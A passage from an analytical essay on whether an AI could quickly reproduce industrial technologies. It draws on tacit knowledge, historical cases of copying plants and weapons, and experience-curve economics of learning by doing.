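People often cite Fogbank as a technology that its own makers lost. Fogbank is the code name of a material that the United States made for nuclear warheads until the 1980s and later needed again to refurbish them. By then the original plant was gone, the makers had kept few records, and nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the old process as well as they could, but the product wasn't right.

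According to an account Los Alamos National Laboratory later published, the cause was a starting material that had become purer over the years. The original makers hadn't known that an impurity in the old version was essential.

So better records of the process or longer interviews with the staff would not have been enough, because nobody had this knowledge. A chemical comparison of the old and new starting materials could have revealed the difference, if someone had kept a sample. An AI might think of the comparison sooner, but it would still have to run the process to learn which difference mattered.

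### Whether a trained model can hold tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, which this discussion has so far attributed only to people. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge as rules that a system doesn't represent explicitly but that causally affect what it does. Davies denied that neural networks have such knowledge, as Chuma and colleagues note. If Budding is right, a model can know things that it can't state, but this doesn't show that it knows what a particular furnace operator knew.

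Ide and Talamàs argue that training stores "tacit-like knowledge" in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Machines can copy this knowledge even though people can't read it as a set of rules. A company can therefore run as many copies of a model as it has computing power for, whereas a human expert can be in only one place at a time. Ide and Talamàs assume this in their economic theory and don't test it.

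If the assumption holds for factories, AI could avoid a great deal of repeated learning. Suppose learning to run a process takes 1,000 trials, and each later site needs 50 more for tuning. A hundred crews that each learned from scratch would need 100,000 trials, while a hundred plants running copies of one model would need 1,000 + 99 × 50 = 5,950. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, since human crews also teach each other. The saving also comes only at the later plants, because the first still needs its full 1,000 trials.

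*The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) describes how the food company NotCo built an AI system named Giuseppe to imitate animal products with plants. (Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist, though the paper says its views aren't necessarily the company's.) One of Giuseppe's early milk recipes contained dill, and the milk came out green. Giuseppe had detected useful properties in the ingredient data, but it hadn't been taught that people don't expect milk to be green.

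NotCo's chefs then made Giuseppe's recipes, tasted them and fed their judgements back into the system. By 2021 more than twenty chefs and food scientists were testing over a hundred recipes a month. The milk that reached American shops contained pineapple and cabbage. NotCo now offers Giuseppe to other food companies.

The green milk is weak evidence about today's language models, since people have written plenty about the colour of milk. The hundred recipes a month are more informative. NotCo can now copy Giuseppe easily, but its staff first had to supply much of the model's knowledge through trial and error.

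A model may also be able to learn from what experts do rather than from what they say. To test this, Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o examples of how novice and expert maths tutors had replied to pupils' mistakes, and asked it to write out the steps behind the experts' replies. They then recruited people who had never tutored maths and gave them these steps, other guidance or none. Each of the five groups had 85 to 99 people after exclusions, and each person replied to five mistakes.

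The guidance GPT-4o drew from the examples narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than guidance based on interviews with expert tutors did. GPT-4o also rated replies for qualities such as usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with those of human tutors. They report that other language models gave consistent results.

This supports the claim that people can't fully describe their own skill, and suggests a way around the problem. But tutoring suits the method unusually well, because the tutors' replies were text that the model could read in full. To learn from a furnace operator in the same way, a model would need a record of what the operator saw, heard and did.

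### Failures that leave no trace

All of these methods depend on data, and people are especially bad at recording what went wrong. In his paper on sapphire, Collins complains that scientists don't normally report how many attempts a result took. He suggests giving the number of runs before the first success and the number an experienced person still needs.

Without that information, a laboratory copying a device can't easily tell whether it failed by chance or because the copy is faulty. One of Collins's interviewees said that large TEA lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If each day's result is independent, a laboratory that built a perfect copy and tried it on three days would have a 51 percent chance of seeing it fail every time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Over ten days, the chance would still be 11 percent.

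A laboratory that didn't know this might start changing parts that were already right. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Neither we nor the group could say whether it had been unlucky or had missed something.

Companies could record much more than they do now. A camera would have recorded the capacitor in its frame and the physicist running thread behind his ear. Automatic logs can also give an AI data from failed runs, which published papers rarely include.

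However, even a complete log can't show the effect of something that never changed. If a plant has bought a chemical from the same supplier for thirty years, its log contains no runs with anyone else's. An AI could copy the whole arrangement, supplier included, and succeed without knowing why, much as Intel's plants did by keeping everything identical. It wouldn't find out that the supplier mattered until the supplier changed something. Binder's forecast also allows an AI to revive the steel mills of 1947, but nobody can go back and put sensors in them.

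An AI can make up for a missing record if it can test its own guesses. Collins and Thorne are sceptical. They discuss a trick version of a well-known probability puzzle. ChatGPT got it wrong in 2023, and language models got it right a year or so later. They attribute the improvement to changes in what people had written, or to corrections people had put in by hand, rather than to better reasoning.

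That explanation fits puzzles that people discuss online, but it doesn't fit the recent results in mathematics. Chuma and colleagues report that a system called AlphaProof Nexus proved 9 out of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and no one had written down those proofs for it to learn from. It could do without them because a program checked every edit exactly. In a chip plant, it may take months to find out whether a change worked, so an AI that lacked the record of past failures there would have to repeat some of them and wait that long for each result.

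## What happened when plants and industries were copied

Some countries and companies copied technologies mainly from documents, while others also had machines or teachers. Comparing their results gives some idea of how much each kind of help mattered. Nobody counted the trials these copiers ran, so most of the evidence is about output, productivity and time.

### Technical books in Japan

Around 1870 Japan had almost no modern textile mills. By 1910 its mills in two branches of the industry got 96 and 98 percent as much output from each unit of capital as Britain's did, while Chinese mills got 79 and 66 percent. (These figures show how well the mills used their machines, not how much each worker produced.)

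Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025) that books explain much of Japan's success. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of the technical books published by 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. They found only 71 in Arabic.

Translating these books into Japanese was hard because the language had no words for much of what they described. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, couldn't read English. When the lord he advised showed him an English book on cotton spinning, translators took a year to put it into Dutch, which he knew. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired him. Meanwhile, government translators began to build new terms from Chinese characters, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for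 the telegraph, and the government published dictionaries to standardize them. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before about 1880, and 2,823 from before 1890.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues first estimated which industries had the most to learn from them. They compared the wording of 460 English technical books, sorted by industry, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The more vocabulary an industry's manuals share with the patents, the higher its score. Textile yarn gets a high score, while lead and charcoal get low ones.

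In Japan, exports from an industry with a score one standard deviation higher grew 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and just before 1910. The industry's productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster, which over 25 years would raise it by about 35 percent relative to the others.

The timing fits their explanation. From 1875 to 1880, Japan's high-scoring industries had slower export growth than the rest. The pattern had reversed by 1895, which was 37 years after Japan opened to trade but only a few years after the surge in technical books. In countries that spoke one of the four well-supplied languages, the score made little difference to export growth, and in the remaining countries high-scoring industries did worse.

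But Japan's government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked there for an average of about four years. A purchasing agent explained that Japan should bring back a "live machine", meaning an instructor, along with each dead one. Students who entered the new engineering college in the early 1870s were ready to run mills by the 1880s, and they presumably helped the same industries that the books did. The timing therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the books from that of the engineers.

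China's stock of technical books grew from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 in the early 1960s, yet income per person in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues blame this on Mao's policies, such as the Great Leap Forward, and regard technical books as necessary but not sufficient for industrialization.

Today's AI can read English, so it wouldn't face the barrier that Japan's translators removed. It would be more like someone copying a technology who can read all the documents but can't talk to the people who wrote them.

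### Stolen documents in East Germany

East German engineers were in roughly that position. Between 1970 and 1989, informants in the West steadily sent them industrial secrets. The engineers shared a language with the West Germans who had produced much of this material, but they couldn't call them to ask what a document meant.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied how this information affected the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each sector. They measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from given amounts of labour and capital. They estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

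That is a real benefit, but it is small compared with the gap that remained. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020), a think tank's summary of an earlier draft of the study, puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's. Combining the two figures suggests that West Germany would have been roughly 4.2 times as productive as East Germany without the espionage (3.6 ÷ 0.867), though the figures come from different versions of the research, so the calculation is only approximate.

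Most of the gains came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and sectors already close to the West German frontier gained more. ITIF reports that the draft's estimate for electronics was a 41 percent increase in productivity. Sectors near the frontier may have gained more partly because a stolen document helps most when its recipients can already do nearly everything it describes. An AI might do better than East Germany's engineers at finding the few valuable items in a large pile.

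East German industry had to cope with central planning and Western export controls, which good documents couldn't fix, so we shouldn't attribute the remaining gap to missing know-how. The estimate also covers only what the stolen material added to the Western books and journals that East German engineers could get legally.

The Soviet Union seems to have gained less from its spying. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) describes Soviet acquisitions that often led to technical dead ends, and notes that espionage competes with a country's own research. A country that keeps copying stolen designs may never train the people it needs to improve on them.

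### Machines with and without teachers

Chinese steel plants of the 1950s provide better evidence on what teachers add, because the Soviet Union promised all of them the same kind of help but gave it to only some.

China was building 304 steel plants as copies of 14 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union was to send modern machinery with blueprints, and experts who would stay for about three years to train engineers, supervisors and skilled technicians. Fires, floods and overloaded factories delayed the machinery. Many experts were also late because they first had to learn to run the new equipment and their translators had to learn Chinese. In July 1960, during a quarrel between the two governments, the Soviet Union stopped all aid. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, and 91 had received only machines. The other 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

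Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed these plants for 40 years. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, productivity and staff, so it seems to have been mostly luck that decided which plants got what. For example, three plants were each supposed to copy the Red October plant in Volgograd:

- Baotou got its blast furnace and its training. A researcher who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and high-quality steel.
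- Tangshan got its furnace, but the experts had to go home before they reached it. The same visitor saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", with many flaws and an enormous amount of scrap.
- Taiyuan got neither, because a fire destroyed its furnace before delivery. It looked new from a distance but was running on equipment like that of the 1930s.

The full sample shows the same pattern, but less extreme. For the first two years, plants with new machines and no training produced no more steel than plants with old equipment. After seven years they produced 12 percent more, but the difference then shrank, and after 20 years Giorcelli and Li could no longer distinguish it from zero. Plants that also had training produced 7.9 percent more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1 percent more after 20 and 48.7 percent more after 40.

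The 40-year figure partly reflects innovation rather than copying. By the late 1960s the Soviet machines were becoming obsolete. The trained plants developed a newer steelmaking process and replaced their old equipment with continuous casting, while China had very little contact with foreign industry. The early years are better evidence about reproduction. The plants without teachers ran during those years, but they produced less with the same machines.

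The Soviet experts taught classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and explained statistics, planning and preventive maintenance. They also introduced a sampling method that cut the time needed to check the composition of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could catch a problem while they were still making the steel. In the earlier five-stage example, this was like learning to test each stage separately. Over time, the trained plants scrapped 7 to 16 percent less of their output than the plants that received only machines.

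Most of this is in textbooks. The Chinese plants needed teachers for it because they had so few educated staff. In 1957 fewer than 35 percent of the engineering and technical personnel in Chinese factories had gone beyond technical middle school. An AI would already know the mathematics and statistics. Some of what the experts passed on in three years at a plant was surely harder to write down, but the output figures don't show how much. The whole effect of the training therefore can't be attributed to tacit knowledge.

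The numbers come from plants in a planned economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li reply that the reports were for internal use, that others in the industry checked them, and that the steel went to customers who could see how much arrived. They also find a similar gap outside steel. Across all the industries in the programme, firms that had received training produced about 41 percent more value added in 1985 than firms that had received only machines.

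### Copying details that nobody understands

Teachers can pass on only what they know. Intel's Copy EXACTLY! method was a way to reproduce the things that nobody at Intel knew.

In Intel's 1998 account of the method, Chris McDonald writes that each new factory used to change a transferred process to suit itself, such as by buying the latest model of a machine or keeping its own way of working. In one generation of chips, each factory learned much the same things independently. In the next, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and reaching equivalent yields took about a year. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) also blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting Intel's output during transfers.

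The engineers changed details that seemed unimportant, but some of them mattered. McDonald mentions air pressure and the temperature of rinse water. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a "catastrophic effect". As with the wire in Collins's laser, someone reading a description of the equipment would have had little reason to think the length was important.

Intel's Copy EXACTLY! policy allowed exceptions only where an exact copy was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. Some engineers asked to use a different pump, with fewer bends in the pipe, if the pressure stayed the same. Intel refused because the two arrangements might behave differently as they aged or when conditions changed. In a Stanford talk, STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel leader says that the factories even have the same paint and tiles. When he proposed the policy to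 21 people, they asked to vote on it. He agreed but said he had 22 votes, enough to outvote them all.

Intel then checked the copy at four levels:

1. The physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures.
2. The result of each process step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. Test structures that show whether a group of steps has worked.
4. The finished chips.

If something didn't match, the engineers had to find out why. They weren't allowed to compensate by adjusting something else, because that might upset another part of the process that nobody was measuring.

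The method works partly because it leaves few possible causes to check when something goes wrong. Suppose a new plant differs from the old one in ten ways and its chips fail. The engineers must investigate ten differences, plus 45 pairs of differences that might cause trouble only together. If the plant differs in two ways, they have two differences and one pair to investigate. In one transfer, Intel's engineers found a subtle fault in the metal wiring of their chips. They reviewed the known exceptions to exact copying, looked for copying errors, and within a week traced the fault to a typing mistake in a recipe. McDonald thinks finding the cause would have taken many weeks under the old system.

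According to Intel, by 1998 its new factories routinely matched the original factory's yield, starting with the first test wafer. This is the best result of any copying effort discussed here, but Intel was assessing its own method.

Intel used this method without fully understanding the process. An engineer who did understand it would copy the hose but choose any paint. Intel copied the paint too, because that was easier than finding out whether it mattered. The drawback was that a plant couldn't improve the process on its own. Engineers with a better idea had to get it approved and introduce it at every site at the same time.

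Copying at this level of detail also requires access to the original plant. A rival with all of Intel's manuals wouldn't know the length of the hose unless someone had recorded it. An AI could therefore use the method to build its second and later chip plants, but not to build its first from published documents.

### When the owner won't help

Weapons makers don't let rivals measure their factories. In a 2019 article, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying advanced weapons has become harder since the early twentieth century. They contrast Germany's success in matching British battleships before the First World War with China's difficulties in matching American stealth fighters. They say this is because weapons have become far more complex. More parts interact, each has to meet closer tolerances, and the knowledge of how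 to make them work together is spread across large organisations. They think this complexity has outweighed the help that modern communications and cyber-espionage give to copiers.

In a jet engine, the gas that drives the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal in its blades. To keep the blades from failing, manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal with narrow cooling channels inside. As with a finished chip, taking a blade apart reveals the design (the channels and the alloy) but not how the manufacturer controlled the temperature as the metal solidified. China began importing modern Russian fighters, engines included, in the early 1990s, but its J-20 stealth fighter still used Russian engines when it entered service in 2017. Chinese engines replaced them only later.

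Jet engines were once much quicker to copy. Britain sold the Soviet Union Rolls-Royce Nene engines in 1946, and within about three years Soviet factories were mass-producing copies for the MiG-15 fighter. The Nene was far simpler than modern jet engines, which fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that complexity makes military technology harder to copy.

China was also trying to match the world's best engines while other countries kept improving them. Copying a 30-year-old design is easier, and forecasts like Binder's don't require anyone to keep up with ongoing improvements. But they do include producing advanced chips, which requires a machine that may be even harder to copy than a jet engine.

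Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on chips. ASML is the only company that sells them, and export controls prevent it from selling any to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One of the main obstacles was the precision optics, which ASML gets from the German firm Zeiss.

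ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines reached the market in 2019. If the Chinese team succeeds in 2030, it will have gone from prototype to working chips in about five years, compared with ASML's 18. But 2030 is a forecast, the two prototypes may not have been equally advanced, and a working chip is easier to make than a commercial one. The team also had much more than documents to work from, because it could ask people who had worked on the original.

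### Copies that came quickly

Sometimes engineers copy a technology quickly without its owner's help. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet Union kept them. Stalin ordered a copy in 1945. Engineers under Andrei Tupolev took one apart and measured its pieces. Their version, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

They did this without Boeing's drawings or staff. They had to rework the thickness of many parts, because American metal came in fractions of an inch and Soviet metal in millimetres. However, they had complete samples and years of experience with large aircraft. The Tu-4's engines also came from a Soviet line that had started with a licensed American design, so Soviet engineers already knew how to make similar ones.

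Soviet engineers copied the B-29 in two years, which was fast, but Boeing had also taken about two years to get from the order for prototypes to the first flight. Copying avoided the risk of choosing a bad design but didn't save much time, perhaps because the Soviet engineers started from a less advanced industry and had to learn to make many of the materials and instruments.

Countries have copied whole industries quickly when the technology's owner cooperated. Giorcelli and Li cite an estimate that China's industrial technology was a century behind that of developed countries in 1949 and comparable to it ten years later. The plant at Taiyuan shows that this can't have been true of every factory. But where Soviet machines and teachers did arrive, China had some of the world's best blast furnaces within a decade, and it installed a few of them before some Soviet factories had them.

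### How much trial and error documents alone remove

All of these copiers had more than documents, so we can't calculate from their cases what percentage of the work documents alone would remove. The cases do suggest that, for a mature technology with good manuals, documents remove nearly all of the search for a design. Japanese mill owners didn't have to invent the spinning machine, and Chinese engineers didn't have to work out the shape of a blast furnace. Even the machines-only steel plants, with blueprints and poorly educated staff, were ahead of the plants with old equipment within seven years.

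Documents remove much less of the tuning. In Intel's older transfers between plants, the new plant could still take about a year to reach equivalent yields, even with the company's own records and engineers. No outsider could expect better documents. Intel eliminated most of that delay only when it removed the differences between its plants.

If a roughly fixed amount of tuning remains, documents eliminate a larger share of the work for technologies that took longer to develop. Suppose tuning takes a year for both the inventor and the copier, and documents eliminate everything else. They would then eliminate 90 percent of the work for a technology that took ten years to develop, but only half for one that took two. Both figures are too high for a technology like the jet engine, because the published record also leaves out much of the process.

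The copiers evidently didn't think documents were enough. In 1876, Japan's government spent about 2 percent of its budget on foreign workers while also paying for translations, and the Shenzhen team recruited people from ASML. But they needed teachers partly to explain published material. An AI wouldn't need that help, so it might get further with documents alone than any of them could. It would still have the problem of the cooling hose, which Intel's own experts didn't know about until it caused a failure.

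## Whether a copier must repeat the learning curve

A copier may get a process working and still make the product at several times the original maker's cost. Factories usually become cheaper to run as they produce more, and an established producer has had years to improve. If a newcomer has to go through the same amount of production itself, documents will get it started but won't make it efficient.

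Economists describe the pattern with the *experience curve*, or Wright's law, named after T. P. Wright, who reported it in aircraft production in 1936. Each time cumulative output doubles, the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage:

C(Q) = C1 × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units made so far, C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply costs fall. If cost falls by 20 percent each time Q doubles, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51.

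Each further 20 percent requires a company to make as many units as it has already made, so a company that has made a million units needs to make another million.

### How much experience a newcomer inherits

The formula doesn't specify whose output counts. Suppose an incumbent has made 1,000,000 units and an entrant has made 1,000, and both follow the curve above. If the entrant can use a share s of the incumbent's experience, its effective experience is 1,000 + s × 1,000,000 units. The ratio of its unit cost to the incumbent's is then (1,000,000 ÷ effective experience)^0.32.

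| Share of the incumbent's experience that the entrant inherits | Entrant's unit cost, relative to the incumbent's |
|---|---|
| None | about 9.2 times |
| A tenth | about 2.1 times |
| A third | about 1.4 times |
| All | about equal |

Suppose an established producer has made a million units and a new entrant has made 1,000. Inheriting a tenth of the producer's experience would remove most of the entrant's disadvantage, because that tenth is equivalent to 100,000 units, a hundred times what the entrant has made itself.

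The disadvantage also shrinks quickly as the entrant produces more. If the entrant inherited none of the earlier learning and made a million units, the average unit would cost about 1.5 times as much as the last one, which is expensive but not ruinous. The disadvantage matters more in a forecast where the economy keeps doubling, since most plants would then be new.

The best-known estimate of the inherited share comes from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which followed 32 firms through seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Early in a generation, as many as 90 percent of a firm's chips could be faulty, and with experience this could fall below 10 percent. Most of this learning is therefore what we have been calling tuning.

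Irwin and Klenow estimated that chipmakers' costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of experience. A company learned roughly a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one it made itself, whether or not the other firm was in the same country.

If a firm learns a third as much from a chip made by a rival as from one of its own, a new chipmaker would be near the third row of the table. Other firms together had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so at that rate a typical firm got more of its effective experience from its rivals' production than from its own.

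Irwin and Klenow mention joint ventures, engineers changing jobs and engineers trading information as ways experience could have spread between firms, but their data couldn't separate these. If the experience mostly moved with engineers, an AI that only reads would inherit less than the estimated third. An AI with access to a chipmaker's own files might inherit more.

Even within one company, people disagree about how much experience carries over between plants. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who compared yields at plants in Germany and Vermont in detail and quickly adopted each other's improvements. They also quote a study of the Japanese industry that found that experience only partly transfers. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* supports the second view, reporting that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where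 they developed it, so a company effectively loses that knowledge when it transfers the process. Intel's exact copying was a way to avoid that loss.

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips helped substantially with the next in only two of the seven generations. Seven firms started making 64K chips without having made the previous generation, while five of the older producers dropped out. A newcomer can therefore do well by entering when the product changes, because the incumbents also have to relearn much of how to make it. But that doesn't help a copier trying to make the existing product.

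Military buyers have sometimes deliberately created a copier. Johnstone (2022) lists missiles, including the Sidewinder, Stinger and Tomahawk, for which a second manufacturer competed with the developer for a share of the orders. A manufacturer that had to repeat the whole learning curve could hardly have competed on cost with a developer that had already made thousands. The buyers presumably expected the second manufacturer to benefit from much of the developer's experience, though they may also have been willing to pay extra for a second supplier.

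### A second shift that didn't start over

A car plant provides a clearer case of inheritance, because a new group of workers took over a process that others had just learned to run. The plant makes nearly 200,000 cars a year in several hundred operations, according to *Learning by Doing*, an NBER research summary. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) used detailed data from the plant to measure defects rather than cost, and found that the average defect rate halved with each tenfold increase in cumulative output. That is about 19 percent fewer defects per doubling, much like the cost curve for chips.

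Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* reports that defects per car fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks. At the average learning rate, a drop that large takes roughly a 200-fold increase in cumulative output. A plant can increase its cumulative output that much in weeks only when it has just opened and made very few cars.

The second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week, yet they began with a defect rate below the first shift's. If what the first shift had learned was mainly in its workers' memory and manual skill, a week of watching shouldn't have been enough to pass it on.

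Levitt and his colleagues conclude that the workers were important for learning but didn't retain most of the knowledge themselves. They say this fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might notice that a door seal tears when it goes on before the window. If the manager then reverses the order, future workers avoid the problem even if they never hear about the torn seals.

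This suggests that an AI taking over an existing factory could replace the crew with robots without losing everything the crew had learned, provided the robots can do the physical work. It is weaker evidence about a new factory. The second shift used the same machines in the same building, where the first shift had already found the faults, so it had much less left to tune.

### Experience that producers lose

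Companies can also lose experience. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used production data from the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner of which Lockheed built about 250. As the experience curve predicts, the labour needed for each aircraft fell at first. But it rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. A curve based on cumulative output can't explain that increase, since cumulative output never falls. Benkard attributes the increase to forgetting, in which a company's experience wears away unless new production replaces it.

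Losing experience reduces an incumbent's cost advantage over a copier. Suppose a company makes 100,000 units a year and loses a fifth of its accumulated experience each year. After ten years it has made a million units but has the experience of only about 450,000. At that rate it will never get past 500,000. If the incumbent in the earlier example had this history, an entrant that inherited nothing would start at about 7 times the incumbent's unit cost instead of 9.2 times.

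If Lockheed lost some of its know-how through layoffs and staff turnover, an AI should lose less, because its owner can save the model and its logs and use them when production resumes. But even a fully preserved AI would need new trials if the machines had worn or, as with Fogbank, a material had changed during the break.

### Why falling costs may not be learning

The numbers in these examples assume that production causes the fall in cost. A graph of cost against cumulative output can't establish that.

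Suppose an industry's costs fall by 10 percent a year because its suppliers keep selling it better machines, and its cumulative output happens to double every two years. Costs then fall by 19 percent with each doubling (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so a graph of cost against cumulative output shows an almost perfect experience curve even though nobody has learned anything from production. Lower costs can also raise output, since a cheaper product attracts more buyers.

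Researchers often have to use prices because companies keep their costs secret. But the first company to sell a new chip can charge a large markup, which shrinks as competitors arrive, so the price can fall even if the cost doesn't. For years people quoted a learning rate of 28 percent for chips, which Irwin and Klenow traced to a US government study that had simply compared average prices with cumulative output from 1964 to 1975.

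Irwin and Klenow tried to do better by estimating each firm's costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed. When they let costs fall with time as well as with experience, the average learning rate dropped only slightly, to 18 percent. But the rate for the 1M chip fell from 18.4 percent to 1.3 percent, and the rate for the next generation rose from 18.7 percent to 31.5 percent. Output and time both increased steadily, so the data for a single generation couldn't reliably separate their effects. The average is more trustworthy than the individual figures, but it also depends on the model.

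Some of the improvement is real learning that firms paid for separately. Jovanovic (1995) points out that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from costly investments at the start of production, such as training workers, assigning extra engineers and starting up new equipment. He still thinks learning by doing matters a lot, and mentions gains of up to tenfold in activities like airframe assembly. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* likewise attributes the learning curve in chips to deliberate work on yields rather than to production volume.

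Most of these doubts are reasons to think a copier need not repeat the whole curve. If costs fell because suppliers improved their machines, a newcomer can buy the improved machines and skip that part of the curve. If costs fell because engineers analysed failures, an AI with plentiful, cheap engineering labour might get the same improvement from fewer units. It would still have to make some units to analyse, and wait for them.

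### Whether a more capable AI would have a steeper curve

Forecasters also use experience curves to estimate how quickly robots would get cheaper. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before their cost halved. (With b = 0.32, cost halves after about three doublings.) The paper bases this range on other industries because it lacks trustworthy data on robots. Its figure for the economy as a whole is three doublings of cumulative research spending, rather than of units produced.

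All of those industries relied on human engineers. In the online discussion of the note, a reader suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should need fewer doublings because it could learn faster from fewer experiments. One of the authors replied that this would move the curve once without making it steeper. If the AI learned ten times as much from each unit, making Q units would teach it as much as 10Q units would teach people:

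C = C1 × (10Q)^(−b) = 10^(−b) × C1 × Q^(−b)

With b = 0.32, 10^(−b) is about 0.48, so the AI's costs would be about half of people's at the same output. Another doubling of output still cuts the AI's costs by 20 percent, because the factor of 0.48 stays the same.

In the author's version, the full shift happens as soon as the AI takes over, which assumes that it can also learn ten times as much from the units people have already made. It might do this by analysing old records, if they are good enough. If it learns faster only from new units, the first doubling of total output after the takeover adds ten times the existing experience, which multiplies the total experience by 11 and cuts costs by about 54 percent. The next three doublings cut costs by about 28, 23 and 22 percent, and the rate gradually returns to 20 percent per doubling. Anyone who measured only the first few doublings would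 think that the AI had a steeper learning curve.

The claim that AI would have a permanently steeper learning curve is much stronger. Raising b from 0.32 to 0.64 would make costs fall by 36 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. After 1,000 units, the AI would have learned as much as people learn from a million, or 1,000 times as much per unit. After a million units, it would have learned a million times as much per unit. The author asked why the AI's advantage should keep growing as it makes more units.

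The reader answered that people sometimes get things right the first time when less capable people would need many attempts. Modern engineers can calculate how strong a rope bridge must be, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures to find out. The reader also asked the author to imagine ten-year-olds with rich parents running a robot company. If ability only shifts the curve, the children should eventually match Tesla's robots by making ten times as many.

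The author agreed that this seemed wrong, and suggested that the children's costs might stop falling much sooner. They might never get a robot to work, or never get its price below some enormous figure. On this view, human producers' costs could also stop falling at some point, while a superintelligence's costs kept falling along the same curve.

A floor changes the formula to C(Q) = F + A × Q^(−b), where F is the cost that remains however much the producer makes. If one producer's floor is $20 and another's is $5, and both start at around $100, their costs may be hard to tell apart for a long time. Eventually the first producer's costs will be almost four times the second's, and more production won't close the gap.

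The author later conceded that a superintelligence might have a steeper learning curve. People may get less productive as a technology becomes more complex, and this might affect an AI less. An AI might also find better ways to organise development, as people did when they worked out the scientific method. Neither side had data on producers whose abilities differed this much, so the exchange doesn't settle whether the slope would change.

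The slope of the learning curve matters less for copying than for long-run forecasts. The entrant in the earlier example has made 1,000 units, against the incumbent's million. If it inherits nothing but learns ten times as much from each unit, its cost is about 4.4 times the incumbent's. If it instead learns at the ordinary rate but inherits a tenth of the incumbent's experience, its cost is about 2.1 times the incumbent's. Adding the tenfold learning speed to that inheritance lowers the figure only to about 2.0. An AI copying a mature technology would therefore gain more, at first, from access to the incumbent's records than from learning exceptionally fast.

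The incumbent's current cost also gives a copier some evidence about the cost floor, since it shows how low an organisation with the incumbent's skills and equipment can get. It is less certain whether an AI could get that low with robots and written instructions, because it might perform like an expert when analysing the data but like the ten-year-olds when fixing the machine.

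## Whether reasoning can replace experiment

Premise 3 of the argument for quick copying is that a capable AI can apply what others have recorded, and premise 4 is that the remaining tuning is small or quick. Both depend partly on how far good reasoning can replace trials.

Reasoning might replace experiment when the information an experiment would provide can be learned another way. For example, suppose a lock has five pins, and the key needs a cut of one of ten depths for each. Someone who knows nothing about the lock might have to try 100,000 keys, but a locksmith who knows the five depths can cut a working key on the first try without ever having touched the lock. The locksmith doesn't need the trials because they would only reveal the depths.

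The same argument applies to a factory. Experience with a furnace is valuable because it teaches the operator how the furnace behaves, and the steel comes out the same whether the operator learned that from ten thousand melts, a textbook or a calculation. An AI that knew how the furnace would respond to every action could work out what to do and would learn nothing from another trial.

This is right if the AI already knows the five depths. Knowing how that model of lock works isn't enough, because each lock has its own set. So people mainly disagree about how much of the necessary knowledge is general, and how easily an AI could get the rest.

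### How thinking can save trials

Thinking faster doesn't help much by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than people would likewise spend most of its time waiting for experimental results.

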